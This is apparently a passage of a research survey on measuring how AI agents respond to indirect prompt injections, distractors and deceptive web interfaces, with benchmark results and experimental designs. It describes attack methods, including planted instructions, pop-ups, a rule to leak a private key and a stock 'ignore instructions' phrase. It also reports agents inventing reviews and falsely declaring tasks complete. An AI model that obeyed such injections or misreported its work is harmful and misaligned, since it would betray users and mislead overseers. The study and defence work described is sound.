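An agent can avoid an attack by getting lost before it reaches the injection. MAI-UI-8B, a small model trained to operate phones, did this in 53 of its 142 runs. It carried out or started the attack in 36 runs, which is 25% of all runs but 40% of those that reached the injection. For the more capable Gemini 3 Pro, the rates were 61% of all runs and 67% of those that reached the injection. Chen and colleagues report the second rate for each model, which removes much of the small model's apparent advantage. The comparison is still not entirely fair, because the tasks on which a weak agent reaches the injection are probably the easier ones.

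Weakness can also protect an agent that has accepted the attacker's instruction, because the agent may fail to carry it out. *WASP* (Evtimov, Zharmagambetov and colleagues, 2025) planted instructions in posts and comments on copies of GitLab and Reddit, and measured partial and full success over 84 attacked tasks. An attack partially succeeded if a judging model classified the agent as having turned away from the user's goal. It fully succeeded if the website's state showed that the agent had achieved the attacker's goal, such as changing the user's email address.

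In one configuration, OpenAI's o1 began pursuing the attacker's goal in 86% of cases but completed it in only 17%. GPT-4o-mini, with a similar scaffold, began pursuing it in 54% of cases and never completed an attack, an example of what Evtimov and colleagues call "security by incompetence". GPT-4o-mini would appear perfectly secure on a benchmark that checked only the final state.

Incompetence probably does not explain the whole gap. Hand-labelled actions from GPT-4o show that it sometimes started on the attacker's goal and then returned to the user's. For o1, diversion often did little harm to the user's task. The model completed that task in 70% of cases, so it was both diverted and successful in at least 56%. A low rate of completed attacks can therefore come from an agent failing at the attacker's task or from it returning to the user's, and only the second is reassuring.

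Citations of such results can easily lose the distinction between partial and complete success. *When Bots Take the Bait* (2026) gives WASP's attack success rates as 16% to 86%, without mentioning that this is the range for partial success. A reader could easily conclude that attackers usually achieved their goals, although no agent completed more than 17% of the attacks.

WASP also shows why the clean tasks need to match the attacked ones. In its results, o1 completed 67% of the user's tasks under attack, but only 21% of the tasks that Evtimov and colleagues took from an older benchmark and ran without attacks. The paper explains that the score was higher under attack because the user's tasks in those runs were much simpler.

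Results from a public competition do not show a general trend of attacks becoming more effective as agents improve, which Evtimov and colleagues had earlier warned might happen. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026) reports that models with higher scores on difficult science questions had slightly lower attack success rates, but the correlation was weak and statistically insignificant (r = −0.31, p = 0.3). A model's family and training seemed to matter more. Science questions are only a rough guide to whether a model can operate software, so these results do not rule out that a particular agent looks safe because it is incompetent.

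Strong models can look safer than they are for other reasons. In *INFUSE* (2026), attacks succeeded in 20% of runs on average but in only 3% for Claude Sonnet 4.6. *INFUSE* explains that a spending limit cut that model's runs short, and warns against treating the result as robustness. *Render Before Reading* (2026) found no successful attacks on Claude Haiku 4.5 under its default prompt, but the agent often put off financial actions because the instructions lacked details. For their main tests, the researchers told it to act without asking for clarification. Putting off these actions may be useful in practice, but it doesn't show that the agent can tell the user's instructions from an attacker's.

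Some newer benchmarks separate these cases better. *LivePI* (2026) has a judge decide separately whether the agent followed the attacker and whether it achieved the malicious goal. *On Task, Off Track* (2026) counts only runs that reached the injection, and does not credit the attacker with a tool call that the agent also made in the attack-free run. The second rule matters because some of the paper's attacks aim for a wrong result close to what the user asked for, which can easily be mistaken for an ordinary error. On AgentDojo, these attacks succeeded against GPT-5.6 Sol 14% of the time on the first attempt, compared with 1% for attacks with a fixed target. Comparing against a single attack-free run catches errors the agent makes regularly, but can miss occasional ones.

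### Content aimed at people, agents or both

Pop-ups and persuasive buttons on shopping sites are harder to classify, because it isn't always clear whom they target. In *Benchmarking Web Agent Safety under E-commerce Deceptive Interfaces*, Shi, Fang and Chen (2026) added seven deceptive patterns to a simulated shop and gave agents 45 shopping tasks. They recorded whether the agent completed the order and whether it did anything unsafe after the deceptive pattern appeared. Unsafe actions included clicking a deceptive pop-up or banner and checking out with an unrequested item or an inflated total.

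In this benchmark, clicking a pop-up or banner ends the run, so the agent fails the user's task by definition and cannot close the page it opened. When pop-ups offered a discount, Claude Sonnet 4.5 clicked in 62% of runs and completed 13% of its tasks. When another model wrote the pop-up to suit the user's request, Claude clicked every time and completed none. These completion rates don't show whether the agent would have recovered after clicking. Clicks in the 2024 study were harmless, so that study likewise could not show how a real pop-up would have affected the agent.

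The personalised pop-ups are also hard to label as noise or attack, because a retailer could show a shopper the same text that an attacker could use to redirect an agent.

In some tasks, the shop adds a donation to the cart or raises the total by 20% without any action by the agent. If the agent checks out anyway, the benchmark counts the run as both successful and unsafe. When briefly warned that websites might not be trustworthy, GPT-5.1 completed 53% of tasks with a donation in the cart, and every run that reached the manipulated cart was unsafe. This would not be an injection under Siu and colleagues' definition, because GPT-5.1 bought what was in the cart without checking and did not follow any planted instruction.

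More detailed safety rules cut GPT-5.1's unsafe rate with donations to 11%, but also cut its completion rate to 9%. The rules forbade it to pay for unrequested extras, so most of the lost completions were presumably orders it declined to place. Sometimes it did better by removing the donation and completing the purchase. A user would probably prefer a declined order to an unwanted donation, but declining counts as a failure in the completion rate.

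GPT-5.1 also failed about half its tasks in the pop-up test without clicking any pop-ups. The main results do not include runs in an unaltered shop, so they cannot show how many of these failures the pop-ups caused. Many probably had more to do with how the model perceived the page. In a later test with the detailed safety rules, it completed 44% of tasks using a screenshot and an accessibility tree, and 63% using a screenshot with labelled items. It clicked no pop-ups in either case.

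In the redirection test, the benchmark changes the destination of the link that the agent should click next. The screenshot stays the same, and the new destination appears only in the accessibility tree. An agent that chose the correct link was therefore counted as unsafe unless it had checked where the link led, which a person looking at the page could not have seen either. With the brief warning, every model had an unsafe rate of 100%.

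In *It's a TRAP! Task-Redirecting Agent Persuasion Benchmark for Web Agents*, Korgul, Yang and colleagues (2026) deliberately combine both kinds of target. Each injection pairs one of seven principles of human persuasion, such as authority or scarcity, with one of five techniques for manipulating language models. Testing these 35 pairs on 18 user tasks gives 630 cases per model. An attack succeeds if the agent clicks the injected button or link once, which takes it to the attacker's site. Across six models, attacks succeeded in 948 of 3,780 runs (25%).

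Because every injection uses both ingredients, the benchmark can compare one persuasion principle with another but cannot show whether persuasion alone works on an agent. It also lacks a plain button with neither ingredient, which would be worth testing because some of the clicks may reflect a general readiness to press buttons. In a comparison on one email task, attacks on Gemini 2.5 Flash succeeded 66% of the time with a button and only 9% with a hyperlink.

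An injection can also remove information the agent needs. In one calendar task, the user asks where an event will take place, and the injection replaces the text in the event's location field. An agent that clicks as the injected text instructs may be obeying the attacker, or it may be looking for the missing location and have nowhere else on the page to look. Adding the same text beside the original location would separate the effect of the attack from the effect of the missing information.

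The main results measure completion of the user's task only in runs without attacks. In 639 attacked runs, the agent reached the limit of 35 steps after encountering the injection, but there is no matching figure for clean runs, so it is unclear how many would have run out of steps anyway. A smaller test on the calendar site reports results for both the injection and the user's task. Gemini 2.5 Flash clicked the injection in 9 of 104 runs and completed the user's task in 13, so it did neither in at least 82. The attack success rate of 9% does not explain why those runs failed.

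A single run can contain two unrelated failures. In one case, GPT-OSS-120B invented ten restaurant reviews, reported them to the user and then clicked the attacker's button. The benchmark recorded a successful attack, but the agent had already failed the user's task on its own by inventing the reviews.

The three studies of clickable lures treat the same action in very different ways:

| Study | What happens after a click | What counts as a successful attack or unsafe run | What happens to the user's task |
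|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang, Yu and Yang | The run continues with one step fewer | Each step with a click | The agent can still complete it |
| Shi and colleagues (pop-ups and banners) | The run ends | Any click | The agent fails automatically |
| Korgul and colleagues | The agent lands on the attacker's site | One click | The main results do not score it |

### Four outcomes and their possible causes

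Checking the user's task and the attacker's goal separately gives four possible outcomes, each with several explanations. The agent's stated reasoning may help distinguish these explanations, but it can mislead. Zhang, Yu and Yang found agents that described the correct next step and then followed the pop-up's instructions on where to click. Repeating a run can also produce a different outcome by chance.

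| User's task completed? | Attacker's goal achieved? | Possible explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | The agent obeyed the injection and then finished the user's task. It accepted a harmful change, such as an extra item in the cart, without following any instruction. It would have taken the same action without the attack. |
| Yes | No | The agent saw the injection and ignored it. It never saw the injection. It started on the attacker's goal and returned to the user's task. It tried to do both but lacked the skill to finish the attack. |
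| No | Yes | The attack drew the agent away from a task it could have completed. The agent would have failed anyway, and the injection gave it something easier to do. The attacker's action made the user's task impossible, or the benchmark ended the run at that point. Two separate failures occurred in one run. |
| No | No | The agent could not do the task even without an attack. Clutter or wasted clicks used up its steps. The injection replaced information it needed. It followed the attacker but could not finish. It stopped out of caution. A fault or a spending limit ended the run. |

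## Building matched versions of the same task

The outcome of an attacked run has several possible explanations, and reading the transcript seldom settles which is right. Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026), in *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, give an example from ActBench, a collection of 24,000 agent runs. Responses from online services carried the attack in 84.9% of the runs where an attack worked, but they also carried it in 84.6% of the tasks the two could classify, so the first figure alone doesn't show that services are a more dangerous channel. They argue that anyone who names a cause should rerun the agent with only that cause changed. For unwanted content, this means running each task in several versions that differ in one stated respect.

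### Four versions of one task

Suppose an agent has to pay a supplier's invoice, and the invoice has a field for notes. The evaluator prepares four versions.

| Version | What the notes field contains | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | Nothing beyond the original contents | S₀ |
| Neutral text | A remark about the supplier's opening hours | S₁ |
| Harmless stray instruction | A request to save the invoice number in a log | S₂ |
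| Injection | An instruction to pay a different account | S₃ |

The three added notes have the same length, sit in the same field and reach the agent at the same moment. On a web page, the addition could be a box of fixed size. The easiest order is probably to write the injection first, then swap its goal for a harmless one, then turn that request into a plain statement. The user's request, the starting data, the step limit and the scoring stay the same in every version.

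This design combines controls from separate studies, and no published agent benchmark appears to run all four versions in this form. The closest study is *Notwithstanding Anything to the Contrary, Ignore All Instructions*, in which Heimann, Taylor and Jacob (2026) took 60 legal contracts from each of two collections and added a neutral clause about notices, a harmless instruction to AI reviewers, or an attack. But they tested detectors, which screen text for injections, rather than agents.

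The results still show why the middle versions matter. On the public collection, a detector from Horizon Labs scored attacked contracts above their clean originals about 89% of the time, but it also scored contracts with harmless additions above their originals about 73% of the time. Much of its apparent attack detection was therefore a reaction to any edit.

The agent tests closest to this design each leave out at least one version. Shahriyar, Barton and colleagues (2026), in *What Counts as the Same Task?*, ran original tasks, tasks with benign edits and tasks with hostile notes, but no separate version with harmless instructions. Mavali and colleagues tested harmless instructions but no attacks. Gadgil, Alexander and colleagues (2026), in *Bad Memory*, planted two kinds of rule in the file of standing instructions that a coding agent loads at the start of a session: a harmless rule about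 licence comments, and a rule telling the agent to add code that exposes the user's private key. This is a good model for the last two versions because both rules appear in the same place and with the same apparent authority.

### Reading the differences

Three subtractions divide up the total loss:

- S₀ − S₁ is the cost of clutter;
- S₁ − S₂ is the added cost of an unrelated instruction;
- S₂ − S₃ is the added cost of adversarial content.

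In an invented example, an agent completes 80% of clean tasks, 74% with neutral text, 70% with a harmless instruction and 58% with an injection. The neutral text lowers the completion rate by 6 points, the harmless instruction by 4 more, and the adversarial content by another 12. Someone who compared only the clean and attacked versions would attribute all 22 points to the adversarial content, nearly twice the 12 it caused.

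Clutter can affect some agents much more than others. In Shahriyar and colleagues' tests of four small models, benign edits did not reduce task completion for three of them. The fourth, Mistral-7B, completed 84% of the original tasks and 78% of those with benign edits. When its prompt warned that notes were untrusted, the figures were 92% and 78%. Comparing only clean and attacked tasks would therefore have overstated the attack's effect on Mistral, though it would have been roughly accurate for the other three models.

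Any of the differences can also be negative. An agent might recognise and ignore an injection, but carry out the harmless request and run out of steps. S₃ would then be higher than S₂, even though nothing is wrong with the experiment.

A success rate on the user's task doesn't show whether the agent also did a stray task. On AgentDojo tasks, Shahriyar and colleagues found that agents completed the user's task and also reached the attacker's goal in 186 of 2,592 hostile runs. In every version, the evaluator should therefore also count how often the agent takes the action that the harmless instruction requests and how often it takes the action that the attacker wants.

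The background rate is how often agents take the attacker's action in the versions without an injection. In the same AgentDojo tests, agents reached the attacker's goal in none of 288 clean runs and none of 288 runs with benign edits, so the injections almost certainly caused the successes under attack. A goal such as opening a settings page or choosing a particular product would have a higher background rate, because agents sometimes do these things anyway.

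*DIBench* (2026) compares runs with and without injected content to tell whether an injection steers a mobile agent or confuses it. The agent chooses among options on a screen, by default ten times in each condition. An injection that steers the agent makes it pick the attacker's option more often, while one that only confuses it also increases other wrong choices.

*Who Pays the Price?* (2026) reran 60 of its cases in an unmodified environment. One of its failure measures was 16 to 27 percentage points higher under attack, and another was 1 to 15 points higher. The paper concludes that attacks caused most of the failures, but the gap alone doesn't show this. A 17-point rise could be from 3% to 20% or from 50% to 67%, and in the second case most of the failures would have happened without the attack. The comparison also had no version with neutral added content, so clutter may account for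 some of the gap.

### Keeping the task the same

Added content can change a task by accident. Shahriyar and colleagues give the example of an invoice that names payee A. A hostile note telling the agent to pay B leaves the task intact, because A is still the right answer. Changing the payee field to B creates a different task, in which paying B is correct. They propose writing down what defines each task and having a program check every version before any agent runs. A version passes if:

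- it is well-formed, with no missing fields;
- only the permitted fields differ from the original;
- the key facts, the links between them and the definition of success stay the same;
- the agent can still succeed by an approved route.

Looser checks can badly distort a score. One shortcut accepts any edit whose embedding stays within a set distance of the original's. An embedding represents text as numbers so that similar texts lie near each other. But adding a note to an invoice can move its embedding further than changing the payee does. With one such limit, an attack appeared to succeed against Mistral on all 64 test tasks. On 38 of them, every counted success came from a version in which the task itself had changed.

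Neutral text can do the same kind of damage. AgentDojo lets evaluators insert text into the identifier of a Slack channel, among other places. Shahriyar and colleagues added text at every insertion point in the Slack tasks, and the stored solution then failed in 40 of 132 cases because it no longer addressed the right channel. In the four-version design, an edit like this would lower S₁, and the drop would look like an effect of clutter.

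Running a stored solution on every version is an easy first check, but it can reject valid versions and accept invalid ones. In another of their tests, with 64 valid cases and 32 invalid ones, the stored solution failed on half of the valid cases because they needed a different approved route. It succeeded on 16 invalid cases in which the definition of success had changed.

### What has to match

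Ideally, the three versions with added content differ only in what that content says.

| Feature | What to keep the same | How a mismatch misleads |
|---|---|---|
| Size | Number of words or tokens, or the area of a box | The effect of bulk looks like an effect of meaning |
| Position | The field, file or spot on the page | The agent may read one addition and never reach the other |
| Timing | The step at which the content appears | A late addition has less of the run left to spoil |
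| Visibility and page view | Whether the content appears in the form the agent receives | A screenshot may omit text that is in the page's code |
| Relevance | How closely the content fits the user's task | A tailored attack beats a random harmless request because it is tailored |
| Apparent source | The sender or author | Trust in a colleague looks like obedience to an attacker |
| Effort | The number of steps the requested action takes | A long detour uses up the step limit |

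The text added to each version should be the same length. *Extended to Reality* (2026), a study of injections in three-dimensional scenes, had a model rate how plausible the scenes looked with injected text, neutral text of the same length, and no text. Ratings with injected text were close to those with neutral text and higher than those with none. Without the neutral text, the effect of adding any text would have looked like an effect of the injected instruction. Heimann and colleagues' two harmless additions are less well matched. The neutral clause has 49 words and the harmless instruction has 21, so a difference in results between them could partly reflect length.

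Two studies isolate the effect of position by moving an identical payload. *Where You Inject Matters* (2026) places it at the start, middle or end of 36 kinds of content, while *The Surface You Test Is Not the Surface That Breaks* (2026) puts it either in a tool's description or in the tool's output. The four-version design instead keeps the position fixed and changes the content. Gadgil and colleagues put each of their three harmful goals in a different file, so they warn readers not to compare attack success rates across goals. Position also affects whether the injection reaches the agent, which happened in only 1,089 of the 2,592 hostile runs in Shahriyar and colleagues' AgentDojo tests.

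*Visibility and page view.* Chang and colleagues define visibility relative to a view of the content. For example, a comment in a page's HTML is invisible in the browser window, but an agent that reads the code will receive it. If the neutral text is in the body of the page and the injection is in a comment, an agent working from screenshots will see only the neutral text and look immune to the attack. *BrowseSafe++* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) checks that each injection appears in four views of its page, and pairs the page with a copy that lacks only the injection.

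Distractors should be equally relevant to the task in each version. Mavali and colleagues found that one model resisted 88% of distractors unrelated to the task but only 50% of those tailored to it. A useful cue next to a distractor also made agents more likely to follow the distractor, so the neighbouring text should match too.

*Outcome Monitors* (2026) studied warnings that a monitor attaches when a tool fails without reporting an error. Its control attached the same warning to the next result that showed no fault. Across 57 workflows, each run with two models, completion was 0.88 percentage points higher with correctly timed warnings than with the control (95% interval −4.39 to 6.14). If warnings help at all, their timing does not seem to be the reason. A comparison with no warning could not have separated the effect of timing from the effect of the warning itself.

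Starting every version from the same saved files may not make the runs comparable. Pakhomov and Nijkamp saved 24 states of a simulated environment in which tools sometimes fail at random, and continued each one with a fixed policy and no model. The restored copies agreed with one another, but differed from the original run in 9 of the 24 states when tools failed 5% of the time, and in 20 when they failed 20% of the time. The saved state did not include the position in the random number sequence, and restoring that position removed every difference. The final scores never changed in this test, but an agent that is bad at retrying might well have failed in one version because of random tool failures.

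### Can harm be separated from wording?

The further drop in performance from adversarial content, S₂ − S₃, is the hardest difference to interpret, because turning a harmless instruction into a harmful one usually means changing its words. The 12-point drop in the invented example compares one attack with one harmless instruction, and part of it could come from a more urgent tone or a clearer request.

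*CARI* (2026), a study of coding agents, pairs malicious requests with benign counterparts but states that the pairs are not equivalent in meaning. In one configuration with an explicit security policy, the agent obeyed a malicious request to clear its execution history in 53% of trials and the benign counterpart in none. Harm alone seems unable to explain that result, so some other difference between the requests, or in how the policy applied to them, must have mattered.

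One partial solution is to put the harm in a button's destination instead of in the text. *Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection* (2026) puts benign-looking pop-ups on pages from ten websites, and varies the pop-up's text independently of the hidden destination of its button. The benchmark's destinations are malicious, but an evaluator could add a harmless one to get two versions with identical wording. The agent has no reason to treat these versions differently before clicking unless it inspects the link. Such a pair can show whether agents check destinations and what happens after a click, but it can't show how they respond to hostile wording.

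Another way to build matched versions is to keep the text the same and change the user's request. In *IBBench-Light* (2026), the user asks the model either to carry out the instruction in a record or to process the same record as data, so the right response depends on the request.

When the wording has to change, evaluators can vary one feature at a time. *Depth-Dependent Indirect Prompt Injection in Tool-Calling ReAct Agents* (2026) keeps the required action and its target fixed and varies only the framing. *LaSM* (2025) combines different sizes, templates and degrees of relevance into 12 types of pop-up.

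Heimann and colleagues built the most fully matched set, with 504 sentences that cover every combination of six functions, two addressees, two verbs, three openings and seven topics. This lets them measure the effect of an opening phrase with everything else fixed. A stock phrase about ignoring earlier instructions raised the average scores of eight of the eleven detectors by 0.46 to 0.90 on a scale from 0 to 1. The other three already gave nearly every sentence a score close to 1. Function mattered much less than wording for ten of the detectors, which flagged harmful sentences at most 14 percentage points more often than harmless ones in the same style.

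The same method would work for agents, but testing 504 sentences would take a lot of compute because each one needs a full run. Using several harmless instructions and several attacks per task would take less compute and still keep the result from depending on one odd pair. These methods don't fully answer the objection, but they narrow down what S₂ − S₃ could be measuring.

### Controlled changes to websites

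Yin, Guan and colleagues (2026) compare clean and altered versions of web tasks in *Constructing Challenging Browser-Use Tasks by Controlled Environment Interventions*. They built 519 pairs on seven self-hosted websites, including an email service, a shop and a stockbroker. Both versions in a pair have the same instruction, starting data and definition of success. The altered version might add decoy products or phishing emails, return server errors, or display a "Saved" message when nothing has been saved. A run passes only if the site's stored data contains every required change and no forbidden one.

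Each alteration had to meet five rules. The same random seed had to reproduce it exactly, the agent had to be able to detect it, and a competent agent had to be able to recover from it with a limited number of extra actions. It also had to test mainly one ability, such as backtracking or checking results, and resemble something that goes wrong on real sites. These rules are also sensible for neutral text and stray instructions.

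For six agents that read pages as text, task completion rates fell by an average of 23 percentage points in the altered versions, with drops of 18 to 28 points. On a subset of 140 tasks, people's completion rate fell by 10 points on their first attempt and 6 when they immediately repeated the task. In about 75% of the agents' classified failures, the agent declared the run finished although a required change was missing.

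Yin and colleagues' catalogue mixes technical faults, decoys and some hostile content, and the average drop of 23 points depends on how much of each it contains. That average is therefore not an estimate of the effect of clutter. False success messages alone account for 16% of the altered runs, and 70% of those runs failed. For someone designing an evaluation, three smaller tests in the study are more useful than the average.

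The first is a dose test, which varies the amount of one thing and keeps everything else fixed. Yin and colleagues increased the number of false success responses from zero to three, and the pass rates of all three agents fell steadily. This is stronger evidence that the false responses caused the drop than a single comparison would be, because an accidental difference between two versions would be unlikely to grow with the dose.

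They also tried increasing the number of decoys, but the results did not change steadily as more were added. Extra decoys can change the page's layout, the sorting and which item comes first, so each increase also made the task slightly different. An evaluator who wants to vary only the amount of clutter could reserve a fixed set of spaces on the page and fill more of them each time, leaving everything else in place.

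Another test repeated 56 tasks with three random seeds and two agents. Each seed generated new records and a new starting state. The altered versions lowered the pass rate in all six combinations of seed and agent, so the drop was not specific to one set of data. The confidence interval for the drop excluded zero in five of the six.

The last is a crossed design, which combines two factors in every possible way to see whether they make each other worse. On 60 tasks with three agents, Yin and colleagues crossed decoys with false success messages, giving four conditions: neither, decoys only, false messages only, and both. The usual measure of interaction between pass rates P is:

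I = P(both) − P(decoys) − P(false messages) + P(neither)

Suppose the pass rate is 80% with neither decoys nor false messages, 70% with decoys alone and 50% with false messages alone. If the two losses add up, the pass rate with both will be 40% and I will be zero. A rate of 30% would make I −10 points, meaning the combination does more damage than the separate losses suggest, while a rate of 50% would make it +10 points, meaning the combination does less.

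Yin and colleagues report an interaction of +6.1 points, with a 95% interval from −2.2 to 14.4, and conclude that the study does not reliably show extra damage from the combination. They do not give their formula, but if they used the one above, the estimate suggests less damage than simple addition would predict. This could be a floor effect, since an agent that already fails most tasks because of false messages has few remaining tasks that decoys could make it fail. The interval includes zero, so simple addition also fits the data.

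A crossed design could test whether clutter makes an agent more vulnerable to injections, which the four versions can't show. The evaluator would run the harmless instruction and the injection, each with and without clutter elsewhere on the page, and check whether S₂ − S₃ is larger with clutter. This would probably take many more than 60 tasks, because the interval in Yin and colleagues' test was almost 17 points wide.

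## Testing whether agents use what is relevant and ignore the rest

An agent that ignores everything in its environment has an attack success rate of zero, so a test that counts only successful attacks will rank it first even if it is useless. Most injection benchmarks therefore also measure how many of the user's tasks the agent completes. This detects an agent that reads nothing, but it misses one that reads the data and refuses every instruction in it, because in most benchmark tasks the user's request already covers everything the agent has to do.

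Li, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *AgentDyn*, argue that this gap makes defences against injection look better than they are. AgentDojo has a few tasks like the one with the landlord's notices, but by their count only 6 of its 97 tasks make the agent revise its plan in response to what it finds. They built 60 tasks in which the agent has to read at least one helpful instruction on the way to the goal, such as a message on a checkout page telling the shopper to log in first. They then added attacks and tested ten defences. These are some of the results for GPT-4o.

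| Defence | Tasks completed, no attack | Tasks completed under attack | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 53% | 56% | 38% |
| CaMeL | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| ProtectAI | 0% | 1% | 1% |
| PIGuard | 10% | 1% | 2% |
| PromptGuard2 | 60% | 21% | 27% |
| DRIFT | 30% | 27% | 1% |

CaMeL has the lowest attack success rate of the defences in the table, but it completed no tasks with GPT-4o or the three other models in the main results. It turns the user's request into a fixed program before the agent reads anything, so the agent cannot respond to what it finds. ProtectAI and PIGuard screen tool output and flag helpful instructions as attacks. PromptGuard2 rarely does this, but when it detects an injection it discards the whole output, including the part the agent needed.

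Besides including helpful instructions, AgentDyn's tasks take about twice as many steps as AgentDojo's and offer more tools, so some of the lost completions may be unrelated to judging instructions. A cleaner test would compare each task with a version in which the user's request already contains the missing information.

### A cue beside a distractor

Mavali and colleagues make that comparison in their Task Alignment Benchmark (TAB). They started with 89 tasks from Terminal-Bench 2.1, which tests agents at a command line, and cut details from each request until Claude Opus 4.7 could no longer complete the task. In one task, the agent sets up a Git server that publishes to a website, and the shortened request leaves out the port number.

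Mavali and colleagues put the missing detail back as a cue in the agent's working environment. They looked at recorded runs of three agents and placed the cue in material that agents read during normal work. If the agents had read no file in common, the researchers altered an everyday command such as `ls` or `git` to print the text the first time the agent ran it. They put a harmless distractor beside the cue. The cue and the distractor each carry their own marker, a short code that appears in the terminal output if the agent has received the text. A program later checks for the file or other trace that the agent would leave by carrying out the distractor.

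Four researchers reviewed every task, and 60 of the 89 needed revision. Automatic checks also carried out the distractor's request alongside the original solution to confirm that following the request would not break the task. Opus could still solve six tasks without the cue, so Mavali and colleagues excluded them. The published counts suggest that the distraction results still cover all 89 tasks. This matters little because those results do not depend on the cue being necessary.

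They report three scores:

- Cue utilization, U, is the share of runs in which the agent completes the task after seeing the cue. It covers only tasks that the same agent can solve from the original, full request.
- Distraction resistance, R, is the share of runs in which the agent sees the distractor and does not carry it out.
- Task alignment is the product of the two, T = U · R.

Limiting U to solvable tasks separates an agent's use of cues from its general skill. Because the score is the product of U and R, an agent can't score high by obeying everything (high U, low R) or by ignoring everything (low U, high R).

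A T of 23% does not mean that the agent behaved correctly in 23% of its runs. U and R cover different sets of runs, and even on the same runs, their product would equal the share in which the agent gets both right only if the two outcomes were independent. For example, an agent that completes half its tasks and resists half its distractors has a T of 25%. The share of runs in which it does both could be anywhere from zero, if it resists only when it fails the task, to half, if it resists only when it completes the task.

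Mavali and colleagues also report the true joint rate for runs on solvable tasks in which the agent saw both the cue and the distractor.

| Model | Original tasks completed | TAB tasks completed | U | R | T | Joint rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 73% | 62% | 85% | 27% | 23% | 16% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 70% | 56% | 77% | 94% | 72% | 72% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 53% | 42% | 75% | 12% | 9% | 3% |
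| Qwen-3.6-35B | 31% | 27% | 72% | 52% | 37% | 29% |

For Gemini 3.1 Pro, T is three times the joint rate. The joint rate is the better measure of how often an agent gets everything right, though it is based on fewer runs.

GPT-5.5 completed more tasks than Opus, but it also carried out 73% of the distractors it saw, compared with 6% for Opus. All ten models in the study used the same scaffold, so the difference comes from the models. The table is evidence that a model can be better at completing tasks and worse at ignoring distractors. It is less useful for choosing a current model, because OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have all released newer ones since.

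The distractors rarely pulled agents away from their tasks. A judging model sorted the transcripts and found that agents commonly used the cue, finished the task and also did the unrequested job. In the damaged-database task, for example, GPT-5.5 listed saving the kernel version as a requirement, while Opus dismissed it because the user had not asked for it.

### What makes a distractor tempting

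Mavali and colleagues wrote three versions of each distractor, which differ in how closely they fit the task. In one task, the agent has to recover lost changes to a personal website. All three versions ask it to save a list of installed Python packages. The loosest cites a general policy on software dependencies, the middle one mentions the website's repository, and the closest says the list will help in the search for the missing changes. Across the benchmark, MiniMax-M2.7's resistance was 88% with the loosest versions, 68% with the middle ones, and 50% with the closest.

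The versions of that example also differ in tone. The loosest states a requirement, while the closest asks politely and gives a reason, so the drop may partly reflect the politeness and the stated reason as well as the closer fit.

Removing the cue while keeping the distractor gives a cleaner comparison. Across the two models in this test, agents carried out distractors 9 to 19 percentage points more often when a cue was nearby. A useful line seems to make the text next to it more credible to agents. A benchmark that puts distractors in files with nothing else useful will therefore probably make agents look more selective than they are.

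The distractor's location mattered less, except when it was in an image, video or other binary file. Agents carried out 66% of the distractors they saw in command output, 53% of those in code comments and 73% of those in data files, but only 11% of those in binary files. The binary group contains just four tasks, and the agents may have been unable to read the text in those files.

### Injection defences on harmless distractors

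If injection defences could separate relevant instructions from irrelevant ones, they would raise R without lowering U. Mavali and colleagues tested six defences on three models. The table shows the results for GPT-5.4 mini.

| Defence | How it works | Runs in which the agent carried out the distractor | Tasks completed | T |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 65% | 36% | 15% |
| SIC | Rewrites all output to strip out instructions | 3% | 1% | 0% |
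| PromptArmor | Strips instructions from output that it flags | 43% | 28% | 27% |
| Firewall | Removes injections unrelated to the user's task | 18% | 24% | 32% |
| Spotlighting | Labels all output as untrusted data | 28% | 34% | 37% |
| RUP | Repeats the user's request after each output | 15% | 30% | 51% |
| Task Shield | Warns the agent about instructions that do not serve the request | 7% | 33% | 53% |

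SIC, the filter that removes cues along with distractors, can also halt a run if it detects a possible instruction left after rewriting, so halted runs may account for some of the lost completions. With SIC on, R was 94%, the same as for Opus with no defence, but U was zero, so R should never be reported alone.

Mavali and colleagues conclude that current defences mostly trade the use of cues for resistance to distractors. That fits SIC on all three models, but it is too pessimistic about RUP and Task Shield, the two defences at the bottom of the table. On GPT-5.4 mini, both more than tripled T and lowered task completion by 3 to 6 points. These results come from a single run per task. RUP also raised T from 33% to 42% on MiniMax-M2.7, but left it unchanged at 37% on Qwen-3.6-35B.

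Task Shield's success did not extend to MiniMax-M2.7 and Qwen-3.6-35B, where it cut task completion from 36% and 27%, respectively, to about 5%. The defence uses the agent's own model to judge whether each instruction serves the user, so Mavali and colleagues suggest that it works only when that model judges well.

Task Shield leaves the output in place and adds a warning, so the agent should still see the distractor. Yet exposure on these two models fell from over 80% of runs to 6 or 7%. Most runs must have gone wrong before the agent reached the distractor, perhaps because the extra model calls for every output used up the time limit. If so, these runs provide little evidence about either model's judgement.

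The good result on GPT-5.4 mini may also partly reflect the wording of the judge's prompt. Task Shield's developers had not released their code, so Mavali and colleagues reconstructed its prompts from the published description. Under the reconstructed prompt, the judge gives a score of zero to logging, audits, registration and the collection of system information if the user did not ask for them, and a large share of TAB's distractors are of these kinds. A fairer test would use kinds of distractors that the prompt does not mention.

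### Needing the text that carries the attack

TAB contains no attacks, so it cannot show whether needing part of a text makes an agent more likely to obey an injection in the rest. *ASPI* (Sehwag, Shan and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to testing this. It takes 728 pairs of a user task and an attacker's goal from AgentDojo and removes one detail from each user request, such as the name of the class the user wants to find in a calendar. The agent has to ask for the detail through a special tool. In the attacked version, the reply contains both the detail and the attacker's instruction.

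Many models that resist injections in ordinary tool output did much worse here. Attack success rose from 1.8% to 34.0% for o3, from 11.1% to 63.1% for Kimi K2.5, and from zero to 4.9% for GPT-5.5, while it stayed at about 2% for Claude Opus 4.7. Asking a question was not enough to cause the increase, because when the agent asked but the attack stayed in ordinary tool output, the change in success ranged from −16 to +5 points across models.

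The reply therefore accounts for most of the effect, but unlike ordinary output, it contains something the agent needs and appears to come from the user, whom the agent is supposed to obey. Putting both the missing detail and the injection in an email would test how much of the effect remains when the agent needs the content but has less reason to trust its source.

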